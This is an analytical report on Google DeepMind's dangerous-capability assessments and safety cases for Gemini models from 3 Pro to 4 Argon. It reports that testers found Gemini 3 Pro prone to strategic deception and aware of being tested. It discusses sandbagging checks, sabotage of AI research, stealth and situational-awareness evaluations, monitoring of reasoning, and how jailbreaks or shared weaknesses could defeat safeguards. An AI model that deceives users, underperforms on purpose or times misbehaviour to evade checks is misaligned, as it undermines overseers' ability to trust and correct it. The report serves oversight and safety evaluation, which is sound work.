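The number of attempts varied between models, so the comparison is approximate. Gemini 3 Pro did about as well as the Gemini 2.5 models on three of the five tasks. It scored roughly twice as high on the other two, which involved speeding up a training program and running an experiment on scaling laws. The scaling result is stronger evidence because it is an average of all runs, so one lucky run can't explain it. Google DeepMind used the average instead of the best run because the model isn't given its score on that task and so can't pick its best attempt.

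### Does the score rule out acceleration?

Google DeepMind described the average as "substantially below the alert threshold" but did not give its value. The threshold must be well above 1.04, because the company had set it higher than human performance.

Such a high threshold makes sense for the automation level. A real research team chooses its own questions, works for months in a large existing codebase and rarely gets an instant score. A model that needs up to 16 attempts to match one expert's solution to a well-defined problem is far from replacing such a team.

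Google DeepMind then used the same score to rule out acceleration. It argued that RE-Bench covers only a narrow part of what AI researchers do, so a model that does badly on it is unlikely to speed up progress much. But Gemini 3 Pro's average score was slightly better than that of the human solutions, and it is low only against a threshold that the company chose for a different level.

A model can also speed up research without being able to do it alone. Suppose writing and fixing code takes up 60% of a project, and a model makes that part three times as fast. The coding now takes 20% of the original time and everything else still takes 40%, so the team finishes in 60% of the time and works about 1.7 times as fast. But if researchers spend most of their time waiting for training runs to finish, even perfect code would hardly speed them up, and it isn't possible to distinguish these cases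 from a benchmark score alone.

Version 2.0 of the framework covered a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate progress substantially, for example to double the 2020–2024 pace. Version 3.0 covers only a model that "has been used" this way. Taken literally, whether a model reaches the new level depends on what has already happened at Google or elsewhere. The best evidence would be records of how much researchers used the model, how long their projects took and how quickly algorithms improved. Google DeepMind published no such records for Gemini 3 Pro.

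Google DeepMind's answer nevertheless became firmer. In August, it had answered "Likely no" on whether Deep Think had reached the equivalent level. In November, it answered "No" for a model that scored higher on the same benchmark. The later answer may well be right, since neither model came close to doing a researcher's whole job, but the published evidence gives no reason for the added confidence.

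### Misalignment: willing but not very able

Outside testers also examined whether Gemini 3 Pro could sabotage AI research, which would matter if Google used the model to help build its successors. They found it better at this than earlier Gemini models, but it did not consistently succeed at complex, multi-step sabotage. They thought it unlikely that the model could cause a catastrophe this way by itself, and Google DeepMind agreed.

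Google DeepMind thinks a misaligned model could cause severe harm in three ways: by sabotaging research, code or decisions. Its researchers have argued that any of these would require stealth equal to that of the most capable people and at least basic situational awareness. The company's framework sets two levels for these abilities combined. At the first, the company can't rule out that, without extra safeguards, the model would significantly undermine human control. At the second, it can't rule this out even when someone monitors what the model writes, including its reasoning.

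| Challenges solved | Situational awareness | Stealth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 of 11 | 2 of 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 3 of 11 | 1 of 4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3 of 11 | 1 of 4 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro look about equally capable at stealth, despite the apparent drop after Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind left out a challenge for Deep Think that earlier models had solved, assuming that Deep Think could solve it too, and probably did the same for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro did better than the Gemini 2.5 models on some challenges and worse on others. Google DeepMind ran these tests on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro and expected the final version to perform similarly. It concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had reached neither level.

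As well as testing the model's capabilities, the outside testers gave it situations in which it could gain an advantage by deceiving people. They reported a "substantial propensity for strategic deception" in certain limited circumstances. Google DeepMind's experts accepted that similar situations could occasionally arise when customers have the model carry out tasks, and that the deception could make the product worse for those customers. They considered severe harm very unlikely because the model lacked the stealth and situational awareness to do anything serious undetected.

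This argument is strongest where people check the model's work, because they will probably catch a model that is bad at hiding its deception. It is weaker where a customer accepts results without reading them, since the model then needs little stealth for a false statement to go unnoticed. People are also likely to check less of the work as they hand more of it over to AI agents.

The argument also fails if the model did badly on purpose, a possibility that Shevlane and colleagues had raised in 2023. Google DeepMind ran automated checks for deliberate underperformance in every domain, and staff read some of the records from the AI research and misalignment tests. They found several cases in which Gemini 3 Pro recognised that it was in an artificial environment, but none in which it underperformed on purpose. Staff also searched records from the model's training and found at least one case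 in which it suspected it was being tested. The model sometimes expressed frustration, in one case writing "My trust in reality is fading", when a situation seemed contradictory or impossible.

Deliberate failure can look like ordinary failure, so these checks depend heavily on the model's written reasoning. In automated ratings, 99.98% of the reasoning samples were comprehensible and 99.85% were informative about the model's output. Google DeepMind also said that, apart from length penalties and minor exceptions, it had not rewarded or punished the model for what it wrote in its reasoning. Such rewards could have taught the model to hide its real aims behind innocent-looking reasoning. Both points make undetected deliberate underperformance less likely, but readable reasoning can still leave things out, and the company did not say how many records its staff had read.

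The model's awareness of being tested also makes the deception findings harder to interpret. Gemini 3 Pro may have deceived more freely than it would with a real customer if it took the outside testers' scenarios for fiction, or less freely if it suspected that someone was judging its honesty.

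## Gemini 3.1 Pro and the 2026 framework

Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, an improved version of Gemini 3 Pro, in February 2026. Google DeepMind ran its full set of dangerous capability tests on the model, mostly in Deep Think mode, which lets it reason for longer. The company concluded that the model had not reached a CCL in any domain, though it had again crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks. Two months later, the company revised its framework and added a lower tier of thresholds, tracked capability levels (TCLs).

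### Gemini 3.1 Pro's results

Google DeepMind published the results in the model card, in a table with a short entry for each domain.

| Domain | Finding | Alert threshold |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Accurate, usable information, but incomplete instructions for critical stages | Not crossed |
| Cyber | More capable than Gemini 3 Pro | Crossed |
| Harmful manipulation | Highest odds ratio of 3.6, the same as Gemini 3 Pro | Not crossed |
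| AI research | RE-Bench average of 1.27, up from 1.04 | Not crossed |
| Misalignment | Similar stealth to Gemini 3 Pro, better situational awareness | Not crossed |

Google DeepMind reached the same CBRN verdict as in November, but on narrower grounds. It had written that Gemini 3 Pro's answers consistently lacked the detail an attacker would need to act on them. It now described Gemini 3.1 Pro's information as "highly accurate and actionable" and based its verdict on the gaps that remained at critical stages. It gave no scores, so readers can't tell how much closer the new model was to the CCL.

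The cyber entry has no scores either. Google DeepMind's verdict on Gemini 3 Pro was based on the model's failure to complete any of the 13 simulated attacks. Google DeepMind found Gemini 3.1 Pro more capable but did not say whether it had completed any of them.

Google DeepMind reported that Deep Think mode made the model considerably worse at hacking after accounting for the cost of running it. Longer reasoning costs more, so an attacker with a fixed budget gets fewer attempts. For example, an attacker might be able to afford either 100 ordinary attempts with a 2% chance of success each, or ten Deep Think attempts with a 5% chance each. The ordinary attempts would give an 87% chance of at least one success, compared with 40% for the Deep Think attempts. Even with a lot of computing power, the results did not suggest that Deep Think mode made the model more capable.

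In AI research, Gemini 3.1 Pro cut the running time of one training program from 300 seconds to 47, half the 94 seconds of the human expert's version. Google DeepMind had called Gemini 3 Pro's average "substantially below" the alert threshold, but described Gemini 3.1 Pro's only as "beneath" it. It did not publish the threshold for either model.

The model also solved three situational awareness challenges almost every time, which no earlier model had done. Its results on the other situational awareness challenges were inconsistent. Judging by their names, the three concern the limit on the model's output, the amount of text it can take in at once and how often someone checks on it. A model that knows how often it is checked could choose when to misbehave, but it would still need stealth, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had not improved at stealth.

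Google DeepMind referred readers to its Gemini 3 Pro report for more detail, but that report came out three months before Gemini 3.1 Pro and so could not contain the new model's results. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, a review, criticized Google for running the tests but giving no details. The criticism is fair, although the review mentions "several" alert thresholds and the card names only the one for cyber. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's safety page still listed only one safety report, for Gemini 3 Pro.

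### Tracked capability levels

Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of the framework on 17 April 2026. It has two new TCLs, one for CBRN weapons and one for stealth and situational awareness. A TCL marks the point at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of significant but not severe harm. Flynn and colleagues wrote in a short note that the TCLs were meant to help the company notice and assess "less extreme risks sooner".

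The CBRN TCL closely resembles the CCL above it, as Google DeepMind's definitions show.

| | CBRN tracked level | CBRN critical level |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | People with low to medium resources | The same |
| Result | A "material risk" of attacks that could cause significant but not severe harm | Additional expected harm at severe scale |
| Alert threshold | No | Yes |
| Safety case | Not required | Required |
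| Recommended security | None specified | Security Level 2+ |

A model that reaches the CBRN TCL needs safeguards against CBRN risk. Staff must test the safeguards and assess the remaining risk, which a governance body must accept before the model is released externally. The safeguards can be lighter than those for a CCL because the company matches them to the potential harm.

The framework does not define the line between significant and severe harm. An attack that killed five people would presumably count as significant and one that killed 50,000 as severe, but readers cannot tell which label applies to one that killed 500. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, whose author works at the AI governance research group GovAI, raised the same objection but still described the extra tier as good practice that other companies should follow.

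The second TCL has almost the same definition as the first of the two exploratory misalignment CCLs that Google DeepMind had used for Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Version 3.1 of the framework reclassified that CCL as a TCL and dropped the other. A model reaches this level if it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without extra safeguards, the company can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

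The new TCL therefore doesn't give an earlier warning than the old level did, and it no longer has an alert threshold of its own. The CCLs in the same domain concern models that accelerate or automate AI research, and a model could be very good at research without being able to hide anything from its overseers.

However, version 3.1 is clearer about what happens when a model reaches this level. Google DeepMind must periodically assess the risk, including from high-risk uses inside Google, such as building security systems or automating AI research. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, it must add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

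This could matter for a model as prone to deception as Gemini 3 Pro, which Google DeepMind had considered too poor at stealth and situational awareness to do serious harm. Google DeepMind could not make that argument for a model at the TCL, and would have to show instead that its safeguards worked or that the model was very unlikely to try to cause such harm.

The GovAI author called this "arguably the most important TCL to get right" and criticised its definition as vague, partly because the framework does not specify which tests would show that a model had reached it.

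### Security Level 2+

Version 3.1 also raised the recommended security for models at the CBRN, cyber and manipulation CCLs. Earlier versions had recommended level 2 on RAND's scale. Google DeepMind now recommends "Security Level 2+", its own extension of that level, which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced outside groups that are not states. Its examples include:

- a dedicated team for insider risk, and background checks on staff with sensitive access
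- searches of the training data for signs of tampering
- practice attacks that imitate well-resourced hackers
- a search for intruders and a response to incidents around the clock.

This partly answers the objection that a skilled criminal group could steal a model protected only at level 2, but it does much less to address theft by governments. Google DeepMind acknowledges that "well-resourced state actors" might want a model that greatly assists cyberattacks, but argues that automated defences and social adaptation would limit the damage from a theft. It reasons that higher security would probably not justify the harm to innovation. That argument depends on defenders adapting quickly, which is doubtful for organisations that run old software, such as hospitals.

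The new standard is also only a recommendation. The company can accept weaker security that it considers adequate, for instance because other developers apply similar security to similar models. The recommendations for the two AI research CCLs are higher, at levels 3 and 4.

### Which releases got new tests

Under version 3.1 of the framework, an updated model needs a new full assessment only if it is materially more capable and the gain could undermine the company's reasons for accepting the risk. To decide, staff look at the model's origins, size and scores on general benchmarks, and they may run a lighter version of the dangerous capability tests.

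Google DeepMind had used similar reasoning before this revision. The *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* relied on Gemini 3 Pro's results because Gemini 3 Flash, from the company's faster and cheaper line, was less capable. Most later releases also relied on an earlier model's tests.

| Release in 2026 | Basis for the verdict | Own FSF report |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February | Its own full tests | No |
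| Gemini 3.5 Flash, May | Gemini 3.1 Pro's results, plus new cyber tests | No |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, July | Gemini 3.1 Pro's results, plus new cyber tests | No |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, August | Its own full tests | Yes |
| Gemini 3.5 Audio, August | Gemini 3.1 Pro's and 3.7 Flash's results | No |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, September | Gemini 3.7 Flash's results | No |

Weeks of expert red-teaming would make little sense for Gemini 3.5 Audio, a set of models for translating and transcribing speech. Google DeepMind also compared each new Flash model with the last fully tested model, rather than with the previous release. This is sensible because a series of small improvements could otherwise add up to a large one without triggering new tests.

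The decision on Gemini 3.6 Flash is harder to defend. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), reports no material increase over Gemini 3.1 Pro in the framework's domains, one of which is AI research. Yet it also reports that the new model scored 63.9% on MLE-Bench, a test of machine learning engineering, compared with 42.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On DeepSWE, which tests long software engineering tasks, the scores were 49% and 12%. Engineering is only part of research, and neither score shows that Gemini 3.6 Flash was near a CCL. But such large improvements in relevant skills were a good reason to run RE-Bench again, and Google DeepMind reported no new result on it.

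Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) and the Gemini 3.6 Flash card both report that the company ran additional cyber tests because earlier models had crossed the alert threshold. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) mentions no such tests, although Gemini 3.7 Flash had crossed the threshold too.

### A weapons alert below the tracked level

Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash three weeks after Gemini 3.6 Flash, according to its *Introducing Gemini 3.7 Flash*. In the original version of the model card, *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), Google DeepMind gave a verdict for each domain and promised that an FSF report would be "published shortly". The full report came out after the model's release, and the company added a link to the card.

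The model crossed the alert threshold for cyber and, unlike Gemini 3.1 Pro, the one for CBRN weapons. It was the first Gemini model since Deep Think with a reported CBRN alert. Google DeepMind tested two attack scenarios with experts, who found that the model gave a modest uplift over web searches. Some of them obtained accurate, usable information for every stage of both scenarios. The company still ruled out "with reasonable confidence" that the model had reached the CCL, because the average red-teaming scores were modest and the experts had to steer the model explicitly to get certain details.

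The need for steering is a good argument that the model wouldn't give an amateur uplift, because an amateur wouldn't know what to ask for. The argument is weaker for the medium-resourced groups that the CCL also covers, since such a group might include a trained scientist.

Unlike Deep Think at its launch, Gemini 3.7 Flash was widely available. Google offered it to developers and businesses at an introductory price well below Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The company said it had updated the safeguards against weapons and cyber misuse, but the model card doesn't show how well they withstood jailbreaks.

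Gemini 3.6 Flash might also have set off the alert, since it scored 76.1% on LABBench2, a test of biology research tasks, not far behind Gemini 3.7 Flash's 82.1%. Google DeepMind had reported no CBRN tests for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

The Gemini 3.7 Flash verdicts show that the TCLs add to the alert thresholds instead of replacing them. An alert is a forecast, whereas a TCL, like a CCL, describes what a model can do now. Reaching a TCL creates obligations even if the company expects no further progress.

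But the verdicts also show that the tiers don't form a simple scale. Gemini 3.7 Flash came close enough to the CCL for severe harm to set off the alert, yet Google DeepMind also ruled out the TCL, which concerns less harmful attacks and which one would expect a model to reach first. The company explained the TCL verdict by saying that the model lacked the "actionable depth necessary to complete priority harm journeys". In the next entry, it reported that some experts had obtained actionable information throughout both scenarios.

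These statements may be compatible. The TCL may concern different scenarios from the two that the experts tested, or the company may have based the alert on the best results and both verdicts on the average. The company does not explain in the card which of these is the case.

### Comparing models over time

A second tier should make progress easier to follow, because it shows when a model has crossed the TCL, even if the model remains below the CCL. So far the TCLs have helped little. Google DeepMind assessed Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.6 Flash only against the CCLs, although version 3.1 of the framework was already in force. The first of these cards to include TCL verdicts was for Gemini 3.7 Flash, in August.

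Later that month, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026) reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro had not reached a TCL either. The company had tested that model two months before TCLs existed. For stealth and situational awareness, the earlier result readily applies to the TCL because the definition hardly changed. For CBRN weapons, the February card shows only that the model was below the alert threshold for a higher level, and Google DeepMind did not say whether it had reassessed the evidence.

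Cybersecurity has no TCL, although a middle tier would be most useful there. Google DeepMind placed Gemini 2.5 Pro, Deep Think, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash all above the alert threshold for cybersecurity and below the CCL. That classification alone doesn't show the sharp rise in hacking scores between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro.

Google does restrict some models because of their hacking skills. The Decoder's *Google ships three new Gemini Flash models* describes Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a restricted version tuned for security work, which a Google team used to look for critical flaws in the Chrome and Safari browsers. Constantin (2026) reported in *Google releases Gemini 3.8 Flash and a cybersecurity variant limited to governments* that Google limited the next such model, released alongside Gemini 3.8 Flash, to governments. Outsiders could have learned from a cyber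 TCL what level of ability calls for such restrictions.

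## Gemini 4: two critical levels not ruled out

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that it could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon had reached two CCLs, one for biological weapons and one for cyberattacks. It had once said the same about Deep Think and the CBRN level, but later decided that Deep Think had not reached that level. Argon was the first model for which it said this about a cyber level. Google released Argon anyway, based on safety cases that the risk remaining with its safeguards in place was acceptable.

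| Area | Gemini 4 Argon | Earlier models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Gains over web search in two red-teaming scenarios; CCL not ruled out | Gemini 3.7 Flash: modest uplift in two scenarios; CCL ruled out |
| Chemical, radiological and nuclear | TCLs ruled out | Gemini 3.7 Flash: CBRN TCL ruled out |
| Cyber | Completed 12 of 12 simulated attacks; CCL not ruled out | Previous generation: completed five |
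| AI research | No significant end-to-end acceleration, though parts of the work are automated | Gemini 3.1 Pro: below the alert threshold |
| Stealth and situational awareness | Passed 14 of 15 challenges | Gemini 3 Pro: passed 4 of 15 |

Google released the model in stages. Kavukcuoglu first announced it on 30 September as a model for coding, office work and cyber defence. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that the first users were a select group of security specialists in Google's Fairwind Program, who got the model without its usual restrictions. The general release followed 13 days later, and Google published a post on the model's safety the same day, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026).

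Deep Think had been available only to subscribers on an expensive plan. Argon was released to the general public, so its safeguards have to withstand misuse attempts from far more people.

### Biology: gains in two scenarios

Red-teamers got more help from Argon than from web search in two attack scenarios. Google DeepMind had also tested two scenarios with Gemini 3.7 Flash a few weeks earlier and had still ruled out the CCL, but it was not confident enough to rule it out for Argon.

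A model can be more helpful than web search without reaching the CCL, because much depends on whether it helps at the stages where most attempts fail. The laboratory trial that Google DeepMind cited for Gemini 3 Pro offers little reassurance on this point, because its novices used models from mid-2025.

For chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, Google DeepMind ruled out even the TCLs, which cover significant but not severe harm. Assessing biological weapons separately is more informative than giving a single verdict on all four types, because it shows where the company thinks the danger lies. It also lets the company concentrate its strictest safeguards on biology and interfere less with, say, a student's questions about reactor physics.

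If Argon deliberately underperformed on the tests, it would be more capable than the results showed. That would strengthen the case for caution in biology, but it could overturn the reassuring verdicts on the other weapons. Google DeepMind's CBRN assessment included a check for test awareness and deliberate underperformance. This check matters more for Argon than for earlier models because Argon did well on the tests of situational awareness.

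### Cyber: every simulated attack completed

Argon completed all 12 of Google DeepMind's simulated attacks, from first access to final objective. The previous generation completed five.

The 12 attacks may not come from the set of 13 challenges that Gemini 3 Pro attempted in 2025. Google DeepMind reported that the model completed none of those. The company may have dropped one challenge and retested a later Gemini 3 model with better tools, or it may have built a new set. The rise from five to 12 is therefore a safer measure of progress than a rise from zero to 12.

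Whichever set it used, the result shows that Argon can link separate hacking tasks into a complete attack, at least in simulation. Google DeepMind had cleared Gemini 3 Pro mainly because it could solve such tasks but not link them, and that reason does not apply to Argon.

When a model completes the whole attack, its user may need very little skill, so the result is also better evidence of uplift than Gemini 3 Pro's failure was of no uplift. Of the two critical levels not ruled out, the one for cyberattacks therefore looks closer to being reached.

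There are still reasons not to draw that conclusion. Twelve attacks are a small sample. Even if they were chosen at random from all attacks of this kind, a model that fails about one in five such attacks could still succeed at all twelve. A simulated network may also lack the alert staff, unusual equipment and disorder of a real one. And the CCL concerns harm, which depends on how many attackers would use the model and how quickly defenders would respond.

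A perfect score also means the test can't show whether a successor is stronger, so Google DeepMind will need harder simulations or different evidence to track further progress. Its published results first included simulated end-to-end attacks only 11 months before Argon's report.

### Manipulation and AI research

Although the critical level for harmful manipulation is not one of the two in doubt, Google DeepMind gave its assessment of that level about 11 pages, more than it gave the CCL assessment in any other domain. It also had outside groups test the model. Short experiments with volunteers are still weak evidence about severe harm, as they were for Gemini 3 Pro.

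Google DeepMind found that Argon had not significantly accelerated AI research and development as a whole, but that some components of the work were becoming automated, with people still involved.

These findings are compatible because a model that does all the coding speeds up a project only modestly if researchers still have to wait for training runs and decide what to try next.

The overall assessment is a better way to judge the acceleration level than the earlier reliance on RE-Bench. But an assessment made at release can cover only how staff have used the model so far. People often take months to reorganise their work around a new tool, so a finding that was correct in October could be out of date by spring.

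### Loss of control: the old argument weakens

Argon passed 14 of 15 challenges in stealth and situational awareness. Gemini 3 Pro had passed three of 11 in situational awareness and one of four in stealth. If Google DeepMind used the same 15 challenges for Argon, it must have passed at least ten in situational awareness and at least three in stealth.

This matters because Google DeepMind had answered signs of deception in Gemini 3 Pro by pointing to the model's lack of stealth and awareness, which safety researchers call an inability argument. *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, shows how a developer could build one for cyberattacks. Such an argument is hard to make for a model that passes nearly every test of the relevant ability.

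Passing the tests does not show that Argon would deceive anyone or could escape the monitoring Google uses in practice, because the challenges are artificial and measure ability rather than inclination. But the company now needs evidence about the model's behaviour and the monitoring. Google DeepMind assessed whether Argon cheats, exploits loopholes in its instructions or oversteps them. It also described measures for AI control, an approach in which developers monitor and restrict a model in case it is untrustworthy.

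People working on AI research slow it down compared with models working alone, but they can also notice sabotage. If Google hands more of the work to models to save time, it will lose some of that oversight. The risks from faster research and from a model that undermines human control would then both increase.

### How a safety case can permit a release

A safety case is an argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The same model could be acceptable as a monitored online service but unacceptable as a file that anyone can download. A CCL describes what the model could do without safeguards, while the safety case concerns the product people use. A company can therefore accept that its model may have a dangerous ability and still argue for releasing it.

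For Argon, such an argument has to establish several things:

1. The company has identified the kinds of help that would contribute most to severe harm.
2. The safeguards withhold nearly all of that help from people who would misuse it.
3. Monitoring catches most of those who get through before they have what they need.
4. Nobody steals the model and runs it without safeguards.
5. The expected harm that remains is small enough to accept.

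An invented example shows how much depends on the second point. Suppose ten groups attempt a biological attack in a year, and a successful attack would kill 10,000 people. Without safeguards, the model would raise each group's chance of success from 1% to 5%.

| Safeguards | Groups denied the model's help | Added expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4,000 |
| Moderate | 90% | 400 |
| Strong | 99% | 40 |
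| Strong, until a reliable jailbreak spreads | 20% | 3,200 |

The model's underlying ability is the same in every row. Strong safeguards cut the added harm by 99%, but whether 40 expected deaths is acceptable is a moral and political judgement that can't be settled by testing. The last row shows that the argument can fail quickly, because once somebody publishes a working jailbreak, every group can use it.

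### What the safeguard tests measure

Google DeepMind described several layers of protection: training, safeguards that act while the model is answering, monitoring and account enforcement after launch, and special access for trusted users. It ran coverage tests to check whether the safeguards against misuse apply to the full range of requests they are meant to stop, and robustness tests to check whether they hold when someone tries to get around them. The robustness tests also take into account how serious each jailbreak is.

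Both results matter because a dangerous request can get through if the safeguards fail to recognise it or if a jailbreak works. For example, if the safeguards recognise 950 of 1,000 undisguised dangerous requests, the other 50 get through even with perfect resistance to jailbreaks. If jailbreaks then work on 2% of the 950, another 19 get through, making 69 in total.

The severity of jailbreaks is also more informative than their number. A jailbreak that extracts a single fact may be of little use to an attacker, while one that works on every question in a field could defeat the whole system. Some jailbreaks also make a model's answers worse, and so less useful to an attacker.

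If a red team tries 300 jailbreaks and none works, the true success rate for attempts like theirs is probably below 1%. Real attackers may succeed more often, because they may think of different methods and, after a public release, they have more people and more time than any red team.

Cyberattacks are harder to guard against than biological ones, partly because defenders need many of the same skills as attackers. A request to find a flaw in a hospital's software could come from the hospital's own security team or from a criminal. A strict filter would frustrate the people Google most wants to help, so the company gave vetted defenders fewer restrictions.

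The second difference is that an AI agent might complete a cyberattack in a single session, whereas Google DeepMind's monitoring of Deep Think relied on a weapon-maker needing many conversations. Flagging that session the next day would help identify the attacker but would be too late to protect the victim. The cyber safety case therefore depends more on safeguards that act immediately.

### What would defeat the argument

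A widely shared jailbreak is the most obvious threat to the safety case. Google could tolerate the quick jailbreak of Gemini 3 Pro because it had concluded that the model lacked the dangerous abilities, but it cannot rely on that conclusion for Argon. To refute the safety case, a jailbreak would have to give reliable access to the most dangerous help and last long enough for someone to use it, so a single embarrassing answer would not be enough.

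The argument could also fail if the layers share weaknesses. Three layers that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together once in 1,000 attempts if their failures are unrelated, but once in ten if the same disguise fools all three. Testing each layer separately can't distinguish these cases, so red teams have to attack the complete system.

Theft would bypass the safeguards altogether, because Google can't suspend the account of someone running a stolen copy. For models at these two CCLs, the framework recommends Security Level 2+, which is RAND's level 2 plus Google DeepMind's extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. This level offers much less protection against governments.

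Members of the Fairwind Program have the cyber abilities without the usual restrictions, so the argument also depends on good vetting and on nobody stealing a member's login. The benefits may justify this risk. Kovacs reported Google's statement that Argon had found a critical vulnerability in software used by hospitals worldwide, and defenders who find such flaws first can repair them. But defenders had less than two weeks before the general release, and hospitals often take much longer to update their systems.

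The safety cases could also fail if the model is more capable than the tests suggested. Google DeepMind chose its safeguards for the attack paths it had studied. Users may find new ways to combine Argon with other tools, or find that it helps at a stage the company had considered safe. The company would then have to reconsider the safety cases, even if every safeguard still worked as designed.

### Who marks the exam

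The main objection to the whole procedure is that Google assessed its own model. Google DeepMind defined the CCLs, designed its tests, judged the results and argued that the safeguards were good enough. Google then decided to release a product from which it hoped to make money. This can cause problems even if everyone acts in good faith, because people who have spent months building a safeguard tend to notice evidence that it works, and a release date discourages further doubts.

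Google has two good replies. First, it reported an unwelcome result when it could have argued that simulated networks are unrealistic and declared the cyber level "not reached". Second, it included separate sections on independent testing for CBRN, cyber and manipulation. However, it included no such section for AI research or loss of control, although the model's abilities in stealth and situational awareness had risen sharply.

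The first reply is weaker than it looks. Gemini 3 Pro's release depended on Google's view of what the model could do, whereas the difficult judgement for Argon's release is Google's view of its own safeguards. Admitting that a model may be dangerous has little consequence for a company if its own argument for release then succeeds. Outside testers who measure hacking skill can't tell whether that argument is sound unless they can also examine the monitoring, the security and the amount of risk that Google accepted.

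*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that governments encourage companies to share their safety cases and help develop outside organisations to assess them. Outside assessment would answer the objection more directly than extra capability tests. The reviewers would need access to the full argument, freedom to try to refute it, and a way for their conclusion to affect the release decision. They could do this without publishing the attack paths or the details of the filters.

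### Carbon and Neon

Google announced a second model in the family, Gemini 4 Carbon, on 28 October and made it available on 10 November. It announced a third, Gemini 4 Neon, on 18 November, promoting it for complex coding and analysis at a lower cost (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*).

The October safety report is about Argon. For several Flash models, Google DeepMind had relied on its assessment of an earlier model, reasoning that if a stronger model had not reached a CCL, a weaker one had not either.

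That reasoning applies less easily to a less capable relative of Argon. Argon may have reached two CCLs, and the relative could have reached them too. It would then need effective safeguards, and Argon's results would be poor evidence that it had them. Two models with similar abilities can differ in how readily they refuse requests and how easily they can be jailbroken, so Google would have to test the safeguards again on each model. A lower price makes this testing more important, because an attacker can make more attempts for the same money.

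## What the reports share and where they differ

Google DeepMind has published some dangerous capability results for every Gemini generation, but it has several times changed the kind of document they appear in. The table compares the date outsiders could first use each model with the date its first dangerous capability results were published. "Alert" means the model crossed the alert threshold.

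| Model | First outside access | First safety results | Kind of document | CBRN verdict | Cyber verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 | December 2023 | March 2024 | Research paper | None (no CCLs yet) | None (no CCLs yet) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | During 2024 | Technical reports | None | None |
| Gemini 2.0 | December 2024 | March 2025 (hacking only) | Research paper | None | None |
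| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 28 April 2025 | Expanded model card | Not reached | Alert; not reached |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 August 2025 | 1 August 2025 | Model card | Alert; at first not ruled out, later not reached | Alert; not reached |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | November 2025 | Model card and FSF report | Not reached | Alert; not reached |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | February 2026 | Model card | Not reached | Alert; not reached |
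| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | August 2026 | Model card, then FSF report | Alert; not reached | Alert; not reached |
| Gemini 4 Argon | About 30 September 2026 (selected cyber defenders) | 13 October 2026 | Safety and security report | Biology: not ruled out | Not ruled out |

The time between a model's release and its results fell from about three months for Gemini 1.0 and 2.0 to 34 days for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Deep Think's results came out with the model. A reader commenting on Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, praised Google for also publishing safety results with Gemini 3 Pro.

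How long users had Argon before Google published its report depends on which users count. In Google's announcement of 30 September, Kavukcuoglu described the model as "rolling out soon". On 1 October, Kovacs wrote that Google was "initially rolling it out" to selected defenders. Zorz (2026), in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*, reported the same day that developers, businesses and consumers would get it later. The defenders' access probably began on 30 September or very soon after, so they had the model for up to 13 days before Google published the report.

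Gemini 4 Carbon raises a more serious question about timing. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) called it Google's "strongest model", with "state-of-the-art cybersecurity" abilities. Google released it to the public on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). On 23 November, Google DeepMind's index of model cards still listed no card for Carbon or for Gemini 4 Neon, which came out on 18 November. The company may have published results elsewhere, but its Gemini 3.1 Pro card said the website had a "comprehensive list" of cards. Argon's results are a poor substitute because Carbon is the stronger model.

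The index also gives an incomplete history. It shows only the latest date for each card, so it lists Gemini 2.5 Pro under 27 June 2025 and omits the three earlier versions that were central to that spring's dispute. Gemini 2.0 Pro has no card in the index; according to a footnote, Google released it "as an experimental model only".

### Tests that the models outgrew

Google DeepMind has used three generations of hacking tests in under three years. Each was hard for Gemini models at first, but they solved all or nearly all of it in about a year or less.

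| Hacking test | Early score | Later score | Time between published scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest capture-the-flag set | 28 of 76 (Gemini 1.0 Ultra) | 75 of 76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | About 13 months |
| Hard key skills challenges | 1 of 12 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 11 of 12 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 8 months |
| Simulated complete attacks | 0 of 13 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 12 of 12 (Gemini 4 Argon), possibly on a different set | 11 months |

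Replacing these tests was the right decision, because a test that nearly every model passes can't give early warning, and the newer tests resemble real attacks more closely.

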